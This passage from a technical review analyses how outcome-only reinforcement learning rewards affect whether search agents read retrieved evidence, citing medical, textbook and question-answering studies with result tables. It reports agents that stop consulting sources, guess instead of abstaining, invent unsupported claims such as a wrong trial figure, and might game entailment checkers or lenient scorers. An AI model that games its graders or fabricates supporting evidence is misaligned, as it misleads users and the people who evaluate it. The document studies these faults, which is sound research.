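| TriviaQA | 49.4 | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| PopQA | 17.7 | 45.7 | 42.3 |
| HotpotQA | 21.7 | 43.3 | 27.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.9 | 38.2 | 19.8 |
| MuSiQue | 5.8 | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Bamboogle | 23.4 | 42.4 | 10.7 |

On TriviaQA, the agent given random passages answered correctly almost as often as the best search engine returned the answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, it answered correctly more often than the engine returned the answer, so an agent that searched once and always relied on the result would do worse on those two sets than one that never read anything. The best engine still improved accuracy on both sets, probably because real agents can search several times.

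The incentive comes from the training questions, which in this experiment were drawn from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Accuracy on both was about twice as high with the best engine as with random passages, so the average incentive for this model should favour reading. Recall would be the better strategy only on questions it already knew. Larger models know more of the answers. In the *LastingBench* experiments, GPT-4o without passages did almost as well on HotpotQA as this smaller agent did with the best engine. A model with that much knowledge would also read better, so its incentive needn't favour recall, but reading would add nothing on more of the questions.

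Poor retrieval lowers p_R directly. It also teaches recall in supervised fine-tuning, but there the training supplies the right answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent has to produce it first. Jin and colleagues found that an agent given random passages quickly learned to stop searching, while one using BM25, an older search engine that matches exact words, searched more as training went on. Searching more makes sense if a second query has a reasonable chance of finding what the first one missed. If each query independently succeeds 30 per cent of the time, at least one of three will succeed 66 per cent of the time, but repeating useless queries doesn't help. Weak retrieval can therefore teach an agent to keep searching, and only retrieval that almost never helps gives it a clear reason to stop.

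### When an agent never learns to search

Retrieving can also lower an agent's reward early in training, because the agent hasn't learned how to search. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a translation agent that could look up idioms, terms and background documents before translating. They used GRPO with a reward for translation quality, minus penalties for malformed or repetitive output. They report that an off-the-shelf model trained this way can stop retrieving entirely. Its early queries are often poor and its search commands malformed, so translating directly keeps getting higher rewards before the model has learned to search well.

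The derivation explains why such an agent may not recover. If it searches in only 2 per cent of its responses, about 85 per cent of groups of eight contain no search. Those groups can't show whether searching helps, and the few searches that do occur are still poor.

Li and colleagues avoided the collapse by first generating translations that used retrieval and fine-tuning the model on the best 40 per cent. The fine-tuned model tended to retrieve every time, so they began reinforcement learning with a penalty on retrieval and later removed it. The finished agent retrieved for 30.6 per cent of Chinese sentences with idioms and 77.0 per cent of English ones. From English to Chinese, it scored 48.25 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, while versions that always or never retrieved scored about 44.5. From Chinese to English, it scored only 0.2 points higher than the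 version that never retrieved.

A model can translate many sentences well without looking anything up, so never retrieving is a much smaller fault in translation than in answering questions about private documents. The collapse also concerns the agent's decision to search, and the agent may still have used search results properly when it had them.

A similar problem can ruin training. Jin and colleagues trained a search agent from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in reasoning, which at first rarely managed to call the search engine. With PPO it learned slowly and reached an average accuracy of 34.4 per cent. With GRPO, training collapsed and it reached only 10.0 per cent, while a general-purpose model of the same size reached 42.0 per cent. Jin and colleagues attribute the early trouble with searching to weak instruction-following, and the collapse to GRPO's less stable updates. The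 general-purpose model averaged 24.1 per cent even with random passages, so the collapsed model's score is too low to be an example of successful recall.

### Charging for searches

Developers sometimes penalize an agent for searching, to save time and money. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes agents that choose at each step between memory and retrieval, with a reward that combines correctness and retrieval cost. If a search lowers the reward by c, reading earns more than answering from memory only when p_R − c exceeds p_M.

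Even a tiny penalty for searching can have a large effect under GRPO when every answer in a group is right, because the penalty is then the only difference in reward. Suppose four of eight correct responses search once, with a penalty of 0.0125, and the other four answer directly. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.00625, so each searching response gets an advantage of −1 and each direct one +1. The searching responses' advantages sum to −4, compared with −1.51 in the earlier group, where one searching response was wrong. A penalty ten times larger or smaller would give the same advantages. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only if the constant is not much smaller than the penalty.

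The 0.0125 is the penalty for each call in Chen and colleagues' full reward for MedAgent-R1. That reward also has terms that favour using the evidence, and these can outweigh the penalty. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove a similar result in *EchoSpec* for penalties on wrong answers. In a group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever the size of the penalty.

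A search penalty like this discourages searching but doesn't directly affect what an agent does with passages it has already retrieved. The penalty matters most on questions the agent can answer from memory, where the developer may want it to skip the search.

### Reinforcement learning can improve recall itself

So far p_M has been fixed, but training can raise it. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested this without a search engine in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They took PopQA facts that a model had failed to give in three attempts and sorted them by how often the subject and answer occur together in a large text corpus. They trained the model on facts whose subject and answer never occur together, which it had presumably never seen, and tested it on facts whose subject and answer often do, which it had probably seen but couldn't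 produce. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so the model couldn't pass the test by learning how to answer one type of question.

Accuracy on the test facts rose from 0 to 10.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 0 to 7.05 per cent for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave less than 1 per cent for both models. Accuracy started at zero because the researchers kept only facts the model had failed on, though it would probably have answered a few correctly on another attempt. The low result for supervised fine-tuning suggests that these chance successes account for little of the gain.

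Zhang and colleagues then varied the training method on the smaller model. It reached 2.4 per cent when trained on its own correct responses, sampled once at the start, and 9.6 per cent when it kept sampling fresh responses as it improved, almost as much as with full GRPO. Repeatedly sampling from the current model therefore seems to matter more than GRPO's comparison of good and bad responses. Search agents also train on fresh responses, so they could improve in the same way, but this experiment didn't include any.

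One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models better at working step by step to a fact already stored in their weights. Asked about medical code 57.95, for example, a reasoning model first recalls the chapter, then the range of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 24 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on a test of such codes, but only 7.5 points higher when both were prompted to work through the hierarchy. The two models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Still, search agents also write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could recall facts in the same way.

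If recall improves during training, a closed-book test of the starting model underestimates how strong the incentive to rely on recall will become. The effect may also reinforce itself, because the agent gets more practice at a strategy the more it uses it. This is also true of reading, so the outcome depends on which of the two improves faster.

Developers can also raise p_M deliberately. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) uses a second model to rewrite retrieved information as reasoning that reaches the answer without a search. It then trains the agent on the correct examples so it can reuse those facts later without looking them up. The method gives this part of the training less weight, partly to keep the agent from ignoring retrieval.

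### Why a guess is never worse than abstaining

When the passages don't contain the answer, a reader can recall, guess or abstain. If the question has a reference answer, exact-match scoring gives 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing earns more than abstaining whenever p is above 0.

This changes if a wrong answer costs λ while an abstention still earns 0. Answering then has an expected reward of p − (1−p)λ, which is positive only when

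$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the reader should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 0.1, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above about 9 per cent. Exact match is the case λ = 0, where it should answer if it has any chance of being right.

GRPO preserves this incentive to guess. Suppose that of eight responses, two guess correctly, three guess wrongly and three abstain. Each correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong guess or abstention gets −0.58. The advantages sum to +1.73 for the five guesses and −1.73 for the three abstentions, so the update favours guessing even though most of the guesses were wrong.

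Yang and colleagues tested how quickly this removes abstention. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with the Search-R1 recipe, using a prompt that explicitly allowed it to abstain. For the test questions, they hid the passage that stated the answer, then queried the search engine repeatedly and hid any other passages that gave the answer until no more turned up. Abstention on these questions fell from 47 per cent to between 3 and 14 per cent within 100 training steps, across three runs.

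Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so the untrained model with the 47 per cent abstention rate must also have declined many questions that it could have answered by searching. Some of those refusals were reasonable, since an agent can fail to find evidence that exists. Training removed a tendency to abstain that was useful but poorly targeted. Llama 3.1 8B rarely abstained even before training, and its rate fell from 5.0 to 2.8 per cent.

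The training prompt may also matter. The released Search-R1 almost never abstained under its own prompt, which doesn't offer abstention as an option, but it abstained on 36.6 per cent of the deleted-evidence questions when the prompt allowed it. The Qwen agent that trained with the option available ended up abstaining on 1.4 per cent. This may be because reinforcement learning discourages only responses that the model produces during training, and Search-R1 seldom abstained then.

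An agent that abstains less often isn't necessarily recalling more from memory. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the question asked which nickname the American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred as a child, and the passages containing the answer were hidden. The agent trained on exact match made up a plausible nickname.

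## Does outcome-only training increase reliance on memory in practice?

In theory, an outcome-only reward pushes a reader towards memory only where recall succeeds more often than reading. Testing whether this happens in practice requires measuring the same model before and after training. Few studies have done so, and their results differ. A medical agent became worse at supporting its claims, and an agent with a mathematics textbook almost stopped opening it. But agents trained on general-knowledge questions searched more and mostly seemed to follow edited passages at least as well as before.

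### A medical agent that stopped supporting its claims

Chen and colleagues built MedAgent-R1 from Qwen 2.5 7B to answer medical exam questions. The agent can search clinical guidelines and drug information, a database of medical terms and their relations, and biomedical abstracts. Before answering, it writes an evidence summary in which every claim should cite a numbered search result.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 38,000 worked examples. GPT-4o planned what to look up for each question, and a larger Qwen model carried out the plan. The researchers kept an example only if the answer was right and a separate model judged that the search results supported its claims well enough on average. They then trained several versions of the agent with GRPO on 12,000 other questions. The outcome-only version earned its reward for correct answers, while the version they recommend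 also had to support its claims.

To measure support, they had GPT-5.5 check every claim in the evidence summaries for 800 questions. A claim failed if it had no citation or if none of the results it cited supported it. Physicians also listed the claims a good summary should contain, and GPT-5.5 compared each agent's claims with theirs. All figures in the table are percentages, except the overlap, which is an F1 score out of 100.

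| Model | Accuracy | Unsupported or uncited claims | Overlap with physicians' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| 7B, outcome-only | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| 14B, supervised | 73.5 | 15.2 | 66.8 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 77.8 | 30.5 | 59.5 |

At both model sizes, outcome-only training raised accuracy by four or five points and roughly doubled the share of unsupported claims. The wording of the summaries also moved further from the text of the search results. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave almost the same rates of unsupported claims for the 7B models (17.2 and 32.5 per cent). Physicians who checked 300 cited claims agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91 per cent of them.

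The paper is unclear about what the outcome-only version was rewarded for. One table describes it as trained with the full reward minus the terms for supported claims, which would leave a small penalty on searching. Another table lists that configuration separately, with 28.5 per cent of its claims unsupported. That rate and the outcome-only version's are both far above the supervised model's, so the ambiguity matters little here.

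The choice of starting point matters more. The supervised model had learned from examples selected for their supported claims, and further training with a reward that ignores support could undo some of the effect of that selection. But the original Qwen model, which had neither kind of training, left 17.7 per cent of its claims unsupported. The outcome-only agent did worse than that model too, though the original model got its passages differently, from a fixed retrieval step.

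Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to answer from memory and add a justification afterwards. Unsupported claims alone don't establish this, as one of their examples shows. The question asks which drugs to give a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a past heart attack. The outcome-only agent searched once and found a guideline that recommends metformin plus a drug from one of two classes with proven heart benefits. It answered with metformin and empagliflozin, which belongs to one of those classes.

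The agent then added two claims that it hadn't looked up. One was that such drugs had cut major cardiovascular events by 38 per cent in a trial. The trial found a 14 per cent reduction in those events, and 38 per cent was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. This error is serious because a doctor could badly overestimate the benefit. The unsupported claims show that part of the explanation came from memory, but the guideline passage that the agent had retrieved supported most of its answer, and the agent may well have taken the answer from there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether evidence supports the claims, not whether it influenced the decision.

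### What the agent can do without its evidence

To test more directly where the answers came from, Chen and colleagues replaced the agent's search results with results retrieved for other questions in one condition, and with a notice that nothing relevant had been found in the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 7B models, with the gains calculated before rounding.

| Version | Its own search results | Irrelevant results | Notice that nothing was found |
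|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Outcome-only | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Gain from training | 4.9 | 8.1 | 9.9 |

When given irrelevant results, the supervised model lost 8.4 points and the outcome-only model lost 5.2. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the outcome-only model largely ignores what it retrieves.

It is good evidence that the model can answer without its search results. As readers A and B showed earlier, that doesn't mean it ignores them when they are useful. By the same reasoning, the supervised model used its evidence to answer between 12 and 70 per cent of the questions correctly, and the outcome-only model between 7 and 75 per cent. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the model's use of evidence could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. A model that had learned to recall more medicine, but still read its evidence whenever it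 had any, would produce the same table. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve recall in this way.

Some of the 9.9-point gain may also come from fewer refusals. The prompt instructs the agent to say when the evidence is insufficient, and the supervised model may have done this more often when it received the notice. Yang and colleagues found that outcome-only training sharply reduced abstention in one of their models. Chen and colleagues don't report how often either version declined to answer.

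An agent without evidence can still get some questions right by guessing. Of the 800 questions, 600 are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, and the rest ask for yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would get about 27 per cent right. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, the supervised model's score of 57.9 per cent would mean it knew about 42 per cent of the answers, and the outcome-only model's 67.8 per cent would mean it knew about 56 per cent. Guessing therefore raises both scores but doesn't explain the difference between them, unless outcome-only training also taught the model to guess better.

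Outcome-only training may have increased reliance on memory. The training questions came from the same sources as three of the four benchmarks, and accuracy with normal search results rose by 4.9 to 6.7 points on those three. It rose by 2.5 points on the fourth, which had no questions in training. However, the fourth also had the highest starting score, which left less room to improve.

The losses of 8.4 and 5.2 points also seem to compare scores on different sets of questions. Chen and colleagues say they ran all the conditions on the 800 questions. Consistent with this, the scores with irrelevant or missing results are exact multiples of one question in 800, but the normal scores aren't. The normal scores instead equal the averages over the four full benchmarks, which contain about 7,000 questions.

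This weakens the comparison of the two models' losses, but not the comparison of their scores without useful evidence, where both answered the same 800 questions and the outcome-only model scored 8 to 10 points higher. The 3.2-point difference between the losses still holds if the 800 questions are harder or easier than the full benchmarks by the same amount for both models. But a score of about 65 per cent on 800 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference could be partly chance.

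An edited-passage test would have shown much more, but the researchers didn't run one.

### Edited passages point the other way

Cheng and colleagues compared several agents when they evaluated Search-G1, and two of them are relevant here. One is Qwen 2.5 Instruct with a search tool and a prompt but no further training. The other is the same model after training with their version of the Search-R1 reward. Both use the same Wikipedia search engine and can search up to four times.

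The test used questions that an agent had answered correctly after searching. The correct answer in the retrieved documents was replaced with another name or value, and the agent answered again. Each table cell gives the prompted agent's figure, then the trained agent's.

| Model and question set | Accuracy (%) | Searches per question | Old answer kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 25.0 → 35.2 | 2.2 → 3.3 | 6.9 → 4.9 |
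| 7B, Natural Questions | 35.2 → 41.7 | 2.2 → 3.1 | 6.1 → 4.6 |
| 3B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 23.8 → 26.7 | 3.0 → 3.4 | 8.5 → 5.8 |
| 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.4 → 42.2 | 2.9 → 3.2 | 7.9 → 5.0 |

The trained agents kept their old answers less often in all four comparisons, and they also searched more. If training had made them rely more on memory, they should have kept those answers more often.

Unlike the original, this version of Search-R1 gives a reward bonus of 0.5 for a correct answer given without searching. The bonus could have distorted the test, because an agent that answers familiar questions directly removes them from the set that Cheng and colleagues edited. The remaining questions would be less familiar, so the agent would have fewer old answers to keep. But on a shared sample of 600 Natural Questions items, the prompted 3B agent gave correct direct answers to 10 per cent and the trained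 agent to 9 per cent, so the bonus doesn't seem to have had this effect, at least for that model.

A bigger difficulty is that the test includes only questions that an agent answered correctly after searching, and the trained agent had more of these. On the same sample, the prompted agent answered 19 per cent of the questions correctly after a search, and the trained agent 28 per cent. If those shares hold more widely, then out of 1,000 questions the prompted agent would have 190 such answers and keep about 13 of them after the edit, while the trained agent would have 280 and keep about 14. The number of old answers would therefore be about the same, and the percentage would have fallen because the total grew.

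Cheng and colleagues also report a graded score that can be used to estimate what happened to the other answers. It gives 1 for the planted answer, 0.6 for an answer that matches neither version and 0.3 for the old answer. It also gives 1 for every correct answer without a search. For the 3B model on Natural Questions, the score was 0.930 before training and 0.917 after. Combined with the shares above, this implies that the prompted agent switched to the planted answer about 78 per cent of the time and the trained agent about 76 per cent. The share of answers matching neither version rose from about 15 to 19 per cent. So although the trained agent kept a smaller share of old answers, it didn't follow the edited passages any more reliably.

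These estimates suggest that training taught the 3B agent to find and read more answers, but changed its behavior little on questions whose answers it already knew. This is evidence against a general shift toward memory, but only weak evidence of a shift away from it.

Another result in the same paper conflicts with the table. On a fixed set of 1,024 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, the graded score for searched answers alone was 0.608 for the prompted 3B agent and 0.534 for the trained one. An average below 0.6 is possible only if the agent kept some old answers, and 0.534 means it kept at least 22 per cent. In the main results, that figure is 5.8 per cent for the same model and benchmark. The number of searches per question also differs, at 1.9 in the fixed set and 3.4 in the main results. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the four agreeing comparisons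 deserve less confidence.

Human judgements agree with the main results, though not decisively. Annotators read 180 correct answers from each 3B agent, all given after a search, and judged whether the retrieved text supported them. They found no support for 38 of the prompted agent's answers and 31 of the trained agent's. The difference of seven answers could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the doubling that Chen and colleagues found. However, these annotators assessed only the answer, whereas in Chen and colleagues' study GPT-5.5 assessed every claim in a medical explanation.

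Another comparison is consistent with some increase in the use of memory. Cheng and colleagues took HotpotQA questions that each agent could answer with the search tool disabled, then let it search. With search, the prompted 3B agent answered only 38 per cent of its set correctly, while the trained agent answered 54 per cent of its own set correctly. Training may have taught the agent to keep a remembered answer when the search results were poor. It may equally have taught it to search and read better, and the trained agent did search more than once on 49 per cent of these questions, compared with 23 per cent for the prompted one. The edited-passage test can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only passages that contained the right answer before the edit.

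### A textbook that the agent stopped opening

Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a larger model, the 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2-Preview, on mathematical proof problems, which require more than facts. For each problem, the model had access to the source textbook with the exercise solutions removed. It could look at the table of contents, search for keywords and read whole sections. Another language model checked each proof against the reference solution, and a proof counted as correct only if it passed all eight independent reviews.

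After training, the agent's accuracy with the book rose from 51.5 to 79.5 per cent. The researchers also tested both versions without the book, with a different book on the same subject, and with parts of the book missing. To remove the most relevant part, they deleted the section the problem came from and the four sections on either side of it. As a control, they deleted nine sections from elsewhere in the book.

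| What the agent had | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own textbook | 51.5 | 79.5 |
| No textbook | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| Another textbook on the same subject | 49.6 | 75.2 |
| Its own textbook without the source section and its neighbours | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Its own textbook without nine other sections | 53.0 | 79.8 |

Training raised accuracy by 28 points with the book and by 16.0 points without it, so 57 per cent of the gain appears even when the agent has nothing to read. The other 12.0 points depend on having the book. Of these, 4.2 points make up for the untrained model doing worse with the book than without it, perhaps because it handled the tools badly. The remaining 7.8 points are how much better the trained agent does with the book than without it.

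The deletions show that this advantage depends partly on what the book says. Deleting the source section and its neighbours lowered the trained agent's score by 4.9 points, while deleting nine other sections did not lower it. Even without those most relevant sections, the agent scored 2.9 points higher than with no book, so other sections seem to have helped as well. The untrained model scored 4.0 points lower without the source material than without the other sections. The difference for the trained agent was 5.2 points, so training hardly changed this kind of dependence.

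However, the trained agent in the table was rewarded for more than outcomes. It earned a bonus for correct proofs in which it had used the book, and a copy of the original model graded each use. When Kong and colleagues trained the same model on correctness alone, accuracy with the book rose to 74.9 per cent, but the share of attempts in which the agent opened the book fell from 36.9 to 6.7 per cent.

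This is the clearest case of an outcome-only reward training an agent to skip its sources. The agent proved 74.9 per cent of the problems by the end of training. At most 6.7 points of that score came from attempts in which it consulted the book, so it proved at least 68.2 per cent of the problems without it. Kong and colleagues suggest that the agent had less reason to look things up as it became better at solving problems alone. The untrained model's scores suggest another reason, that the book lowered its accuracy at the start.

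Skipping the book also cost the agent some accuracy, which reached 77.0 per cent with the bonus for using the book and 79.5 per cent with the grading as well. A policy that read more would therefore have earned more reward even on correctness alone, but training on correctness didn't produce one. An agent that rarely opens the book has few chances to learn how to use it well, as the translation agent that stopped retrieving showed.

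A proof requires reasoning, not just recall, so when the agent didn't read, it may have worked out steps that it had never memorised. The drop is also in how often the agent chose to look something up, so it doesn't show whether the agent ignored sections that it had opened.

Other models in the study got textbook material in the prompt, so they couldn't choose to skip it, and were rewarded only for correctness. Before training, the three ways of choosing the material raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points over having no book. After training, these models scored an average of 3.6 points higher than one trained without a book. The benefit fell from 6.5 to 4.6 points for sections that matched a keyword search and from 5.2 to 2.5 for the source section. It rose from 1.0 to 3.7 points when the researchers supplied as much of the book as would fit. Outcome-only training therefore had no consistent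 effect on how much the supplied text helped. This comparison has the usual weakness of closed-book tests.

### An audit with no starting point

Zhou and colleagues audited six released search agents that had been trained with outcome-based rewards. Using a language model as the judge, they found that 56 per cent of the reasoning steps by the main 7B version of Search-R1 on HotpotQA made proper use of the retrieved text. The audit has no score for the same models before training, so it can't show whether training raised or lowered this figure, and the figure alone doesn't support the claim that outcome-only training teaches agents to ignore evidence.

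The scores also vary too much for the type of reward to be the whole explanation, and outcome-based rewards are evidently compatible with very different styles of reasoning. The judge approved 59 per cent of the steps for one version of ReSearch, but only 16 per cent for the 7B version of another agent, DeSA, and 8 per cent for the 3B version. The 7B DeSA was still almost as accurate as Search-R1 on the same questions, answering 42.4 per cent correctly against 43.3 per cent.

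A low score can also have several causes, because the judge rejected reasoning that ignored, contradicted or went beyond the retrieved text. An agent that misread a passage would therefore fail just as one that answered from memory would. HotpotQA's questions draw on several texts, which gives an agent more chances to misread one, and most of the agents did score lower on them than on Natural Questions.

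The medical study is a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Chen and colleagues ran the released Search-R1 on their medical questions and found that 25.2 per cent of its claims lacked support, compared with 17.7 per cent for the Qwen model with fixed retrieval. However, Search-R1 had trained only on general questions, and Chen and colleagues note that the unfamiliar subject may account for some of its unsupported claims. The reward or the way each system retrieved its passages could also explain the difference.

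### Why might the results disagree?

One possible explanation is that outcome-only training strengthens reliance on whichever source was already working better, memory or retrieved passages, as the incentive argument predicts. No study has tested this by changing one condition at a time, but the starting scores allow a rough check.

In the textbook study, the untrained model did 4.2 points worse with the book than without it, and training on correctness alone almost eliminated its use of the book. On Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues' prompted agents scored higher with search than the same models without it, by 10.8 points at 3B and 14.0 points at 7B, and these agents learned to search more. Both results fit the hypothesis.

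The medical agent fits less well. Before reinforcement learning, it was about 12 points more accurate when given its own search results than when told that nothing had been found, a benefit similar to that of search on Natural Questions. But it could already answer 58 per cent of the questions without evidence, compared with 14 per cent for the 3B model and 21 per cent for the 7B model on Natural Questions. On average, the reward should have favoured reading, and where recall worked equally well, it gave the agent no reason to prefer recall.

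The comparison of model sizes doesn't support the hypothesis either. The share of unsupported claims rose by 15.3 points in both the 7B and the 14B medical agents. If the hypothesis were right, the rise might be larger in the 14B agent, because larger models generally know more. This is only a weak objection, since Chen and colleagues don't report how well the 14B model did without evidence.

Task format may explain the medical result better. MedAgent-R1 has to write a cited explanation as well as an answer, but the outcome-only reward gives no credit for the explanation. Training could therefore make the explanations worse without changing where the answers come from. Search agents that give only short answers write no comparable explanations, and annotators who judged just their answers found no increase in unsupported ones.

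The measures can also disagree about a single agent. If training taught an agent new facts and made it read more carefully, its accuracy without passages would rise, which Chen and colleagues would interpret as greater reliance on memory. The agent would also keep its old answers less often when someone edited the passages, which Cheng and colleagues would interpret as greater dependence on evidence.

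To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model with the same outcome-only reward on two sets of questions, one on which the model does better without searching and one on which searching helps. They would then take a fixed group of questions that every version, including the original, can answer from memory, edit the passages to give a different answer, and count how often each version gives the old answer, the new one or another. If the hypothesis is right, old answers should become more common after training on the first set but not the second. Running the same test on the supervised and outcome-only versions of MedAgent-R1 would show whether its answers, like its explanations, came to rely more on memory.

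## Which training signals keep a reader dependent on its passages?

An outcome-only reward gives an agent the same credit whether it read the answer or recalled it. Developers who want the agent to read therefore have to reward something else as well, or change the questions it trains on. Some have a second model check whether the retrieved text supports what the agent writes. Others alter or delete passages during training and reward the agent for reacting to the change. Developers can also choose training data on which answering from memory earns no reward overall.

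### Credit only for supported answers

Chen and colleagues designed the full reward for MedAgent-R1 to stop outcome-only training from spoiling the agent's explanations. For each claim in the agent's evidence summary, a small language model estimates the probability that the cited search result entails it, and uses the highest value if a claim cites several results. The support score r_faith is the average over all claims, provided that each of them scores above 0.7. If any claim falls short or cites nothing, r_faith is −0.5. The full reward is

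$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next factor, the gate, is 1 if the support score is positive and 0 otherwise. r_valid is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and r_concise is minus the number of searches divided by eight, with a minimum of −1.

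Suppose an agent makes three searches, all of which return relevant text, and its supported claims score 0.9 on average.

| Answer | Claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All supported | 1.61 |
| Right | One unsupported | −0.09 |
| Wrong | All supported | 0.61 |
| Wrong | One unsupported | −0.09 |

The agent gets no credit for a right answer if it makes even one unsupported claim. It would earn more reward for a wrong answer with a well-supported explanation. This did not lower its accuracy, although it could have. The table shows the 7B agent's results as percentages, except for overlap, which is an F1 score out of 100.

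| Reward | Accuracy | Unsupported or uncited claims | Overlap with physicians' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| Full | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| Full, without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8 | 74.2 |
| Full, without gate or support score | 74.8 | 28.5 | 61.3 |
| Full, without r_valid | 73.4 | 6.5 | 79.8 |
| Full, without r_concise | 74.9 | 5.8 | 81.5 |

The 14B agent did about as well, with 78.4 per cent accuracy and 4.3 per cent of its claims unsupported. GPT-4o was more accurate with the same search tools (84.3 per cent), but 8.8 per cent of its claims were unsupported.

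The graded term, 0.5 r_faith, seems to have a larger effect than the gate, which Chen and colleagues call necessary. Removing the gate raised the share of unsupported claims from 4.7 to 12.8 per cent, but even without it, the graded term cut that share from 28.5 to 12.8 per cent and raised the overlap from 61.3 to 74.2. When Chen and colleagues kept the gate and reduced the term's weight to 0.1, the overlap was only 65.3.

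An agent might learn to satisfy the entailment model without supporting its claims. In a test on 200 annotated pairs, that model missed about one in six unsupported claims. However, the 4.7 per cent figure comes from GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training. Physicians also read 150 cited claims from each agent and found 5.2 per cent unsupported with the full reward, against 29.9 per cent for the outcome-only agent. The full reward did not make the agent vaguer than the outcome-only one, since its sentences named slightly more medical terms. When the graded term had twice its usual weight, though, the agent began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about a point.

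### Finding support for a recalled answer

The gate checks only the text of a response, so it can't distinguish an answer read from a passage from one the agent found evidence for afterwards. In the earlier group of eight responses, four read the passages, of which three were correct, and four recalled the right answer. Under the outcome-only reward, the advantages summed to −1.51 for reading and +1.51 for recalling. If each recalled answer comes with an unsupported claim, the sums for the gated accuracy term alone become +3.10 for reading and −3.10 for recalling. If the agent instead finds a passage to cite for each recalled answer, all four pass the gate and the sums return to −1.51 and +1.51.

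This seems to happen in one of Chen and colleagues' own examples, the question about the diabetic patient with a past heart attack, to which the outcome-only agent had added a wrong trial result from memory. The agent trained with the full reward began with the same guideline, which recommends metformin plus a drug from one of two classes. The passage names no drug in either class, but the agent next searched for trials of empagliflozin, so it had apparently chosen the drug from memory and then looked for evidence. It found the trial report, correctly gave the 38 per cent reduction in cardiovascular deaths, and recommended empagliflozin.

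This is a good answer, and a careful doctor might work the same way. The retrieved report corrected the kind of error the outcome-only agent had made. But the choice of drug still came from memory, and it would have earned the same reward if the evidence had led to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce that the evidence supports the answer, but not that the agent used the evidence to reach it.

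One reported test does bear on whether the agents' answers depend on the retrieved passages. When the agents were given search results from other questions, the full agent's accuracy fell by 16.6 points to 58.5 per cent, while the outcome-only agent's fell by 5.2 points. When they were told that nothing had been found, the full agent scored 54.6 per cent and the outcome-only agent 67.8. The two falls may again compare different sets of questions, but the scores without useful evidence are for the same 800 questions.

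By the reasoning used for readers A and B, the full agent needed its evidence for at least 20 per cent of the questions, and the outcome-only agent for at least 7 per cent. But this assumes that an agent answers from memory whenever it can, and the gate trains the agent not to, because an answer with no evidence to cite earns no accuracy credit. The agent also scored 3.3 points below the supervised version it started from, and further training seems unlikely to have erased that much medical knowledge. The agent may have been declining or hedging on questions it could have answered. A developer might want that in medicine, but it would make the test overstate how much the agent uses evidence when it has some.

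The gate also stays closed if the agent never searches, so the agent has to search even for questions it could reliably answer from memory. It averaged 2.8 searches and 8.1 seconds per question, compared with 4.5 seconds for the untrained model with a single retrieval step.

### Scoring the steps in between

Zhou and colleagues' method, VERITAS, trains a search agent with PPO and rewards its reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning rewards depend on whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after each search uses the results properly, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. Compared with a similar version of Search-R1, the trained agent scored about 14 per cent higher on use of the results and about 7.7 per cent higher on the link between reasoning and answer, and it was at least as accurate.

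The agent had trained on these criteria, so its higher scores on them aren't surprising. Only the check on how the agent uses its results involves the retrieved text. The final link passes if the reasoning entails the answer or contains its words, so an agent could pass by recalling "Paris", writing it in its reasoning and then repeating it. The check on the results is harder to satisfy from memory, but an agent could still summarise a passage accurately and take its answer from elsewhere.

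Automatic scorers also vary in reliability. Zhou and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with another scorer, apparently the reward model used in training. On Natural Questions, the two agreed on 88 per cent of the main Search-R1 agent's steps, but only 73 per cent of those from the version whose reasoning contained little of use. The second scorer approved 34 per cent of that version's steps, while Claude approved 24 per cent. An agent rewarded by the more lenient scorer could learn to write more of whatever that scorer wrongly approves.

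### Rewarding a reaction to altered passages

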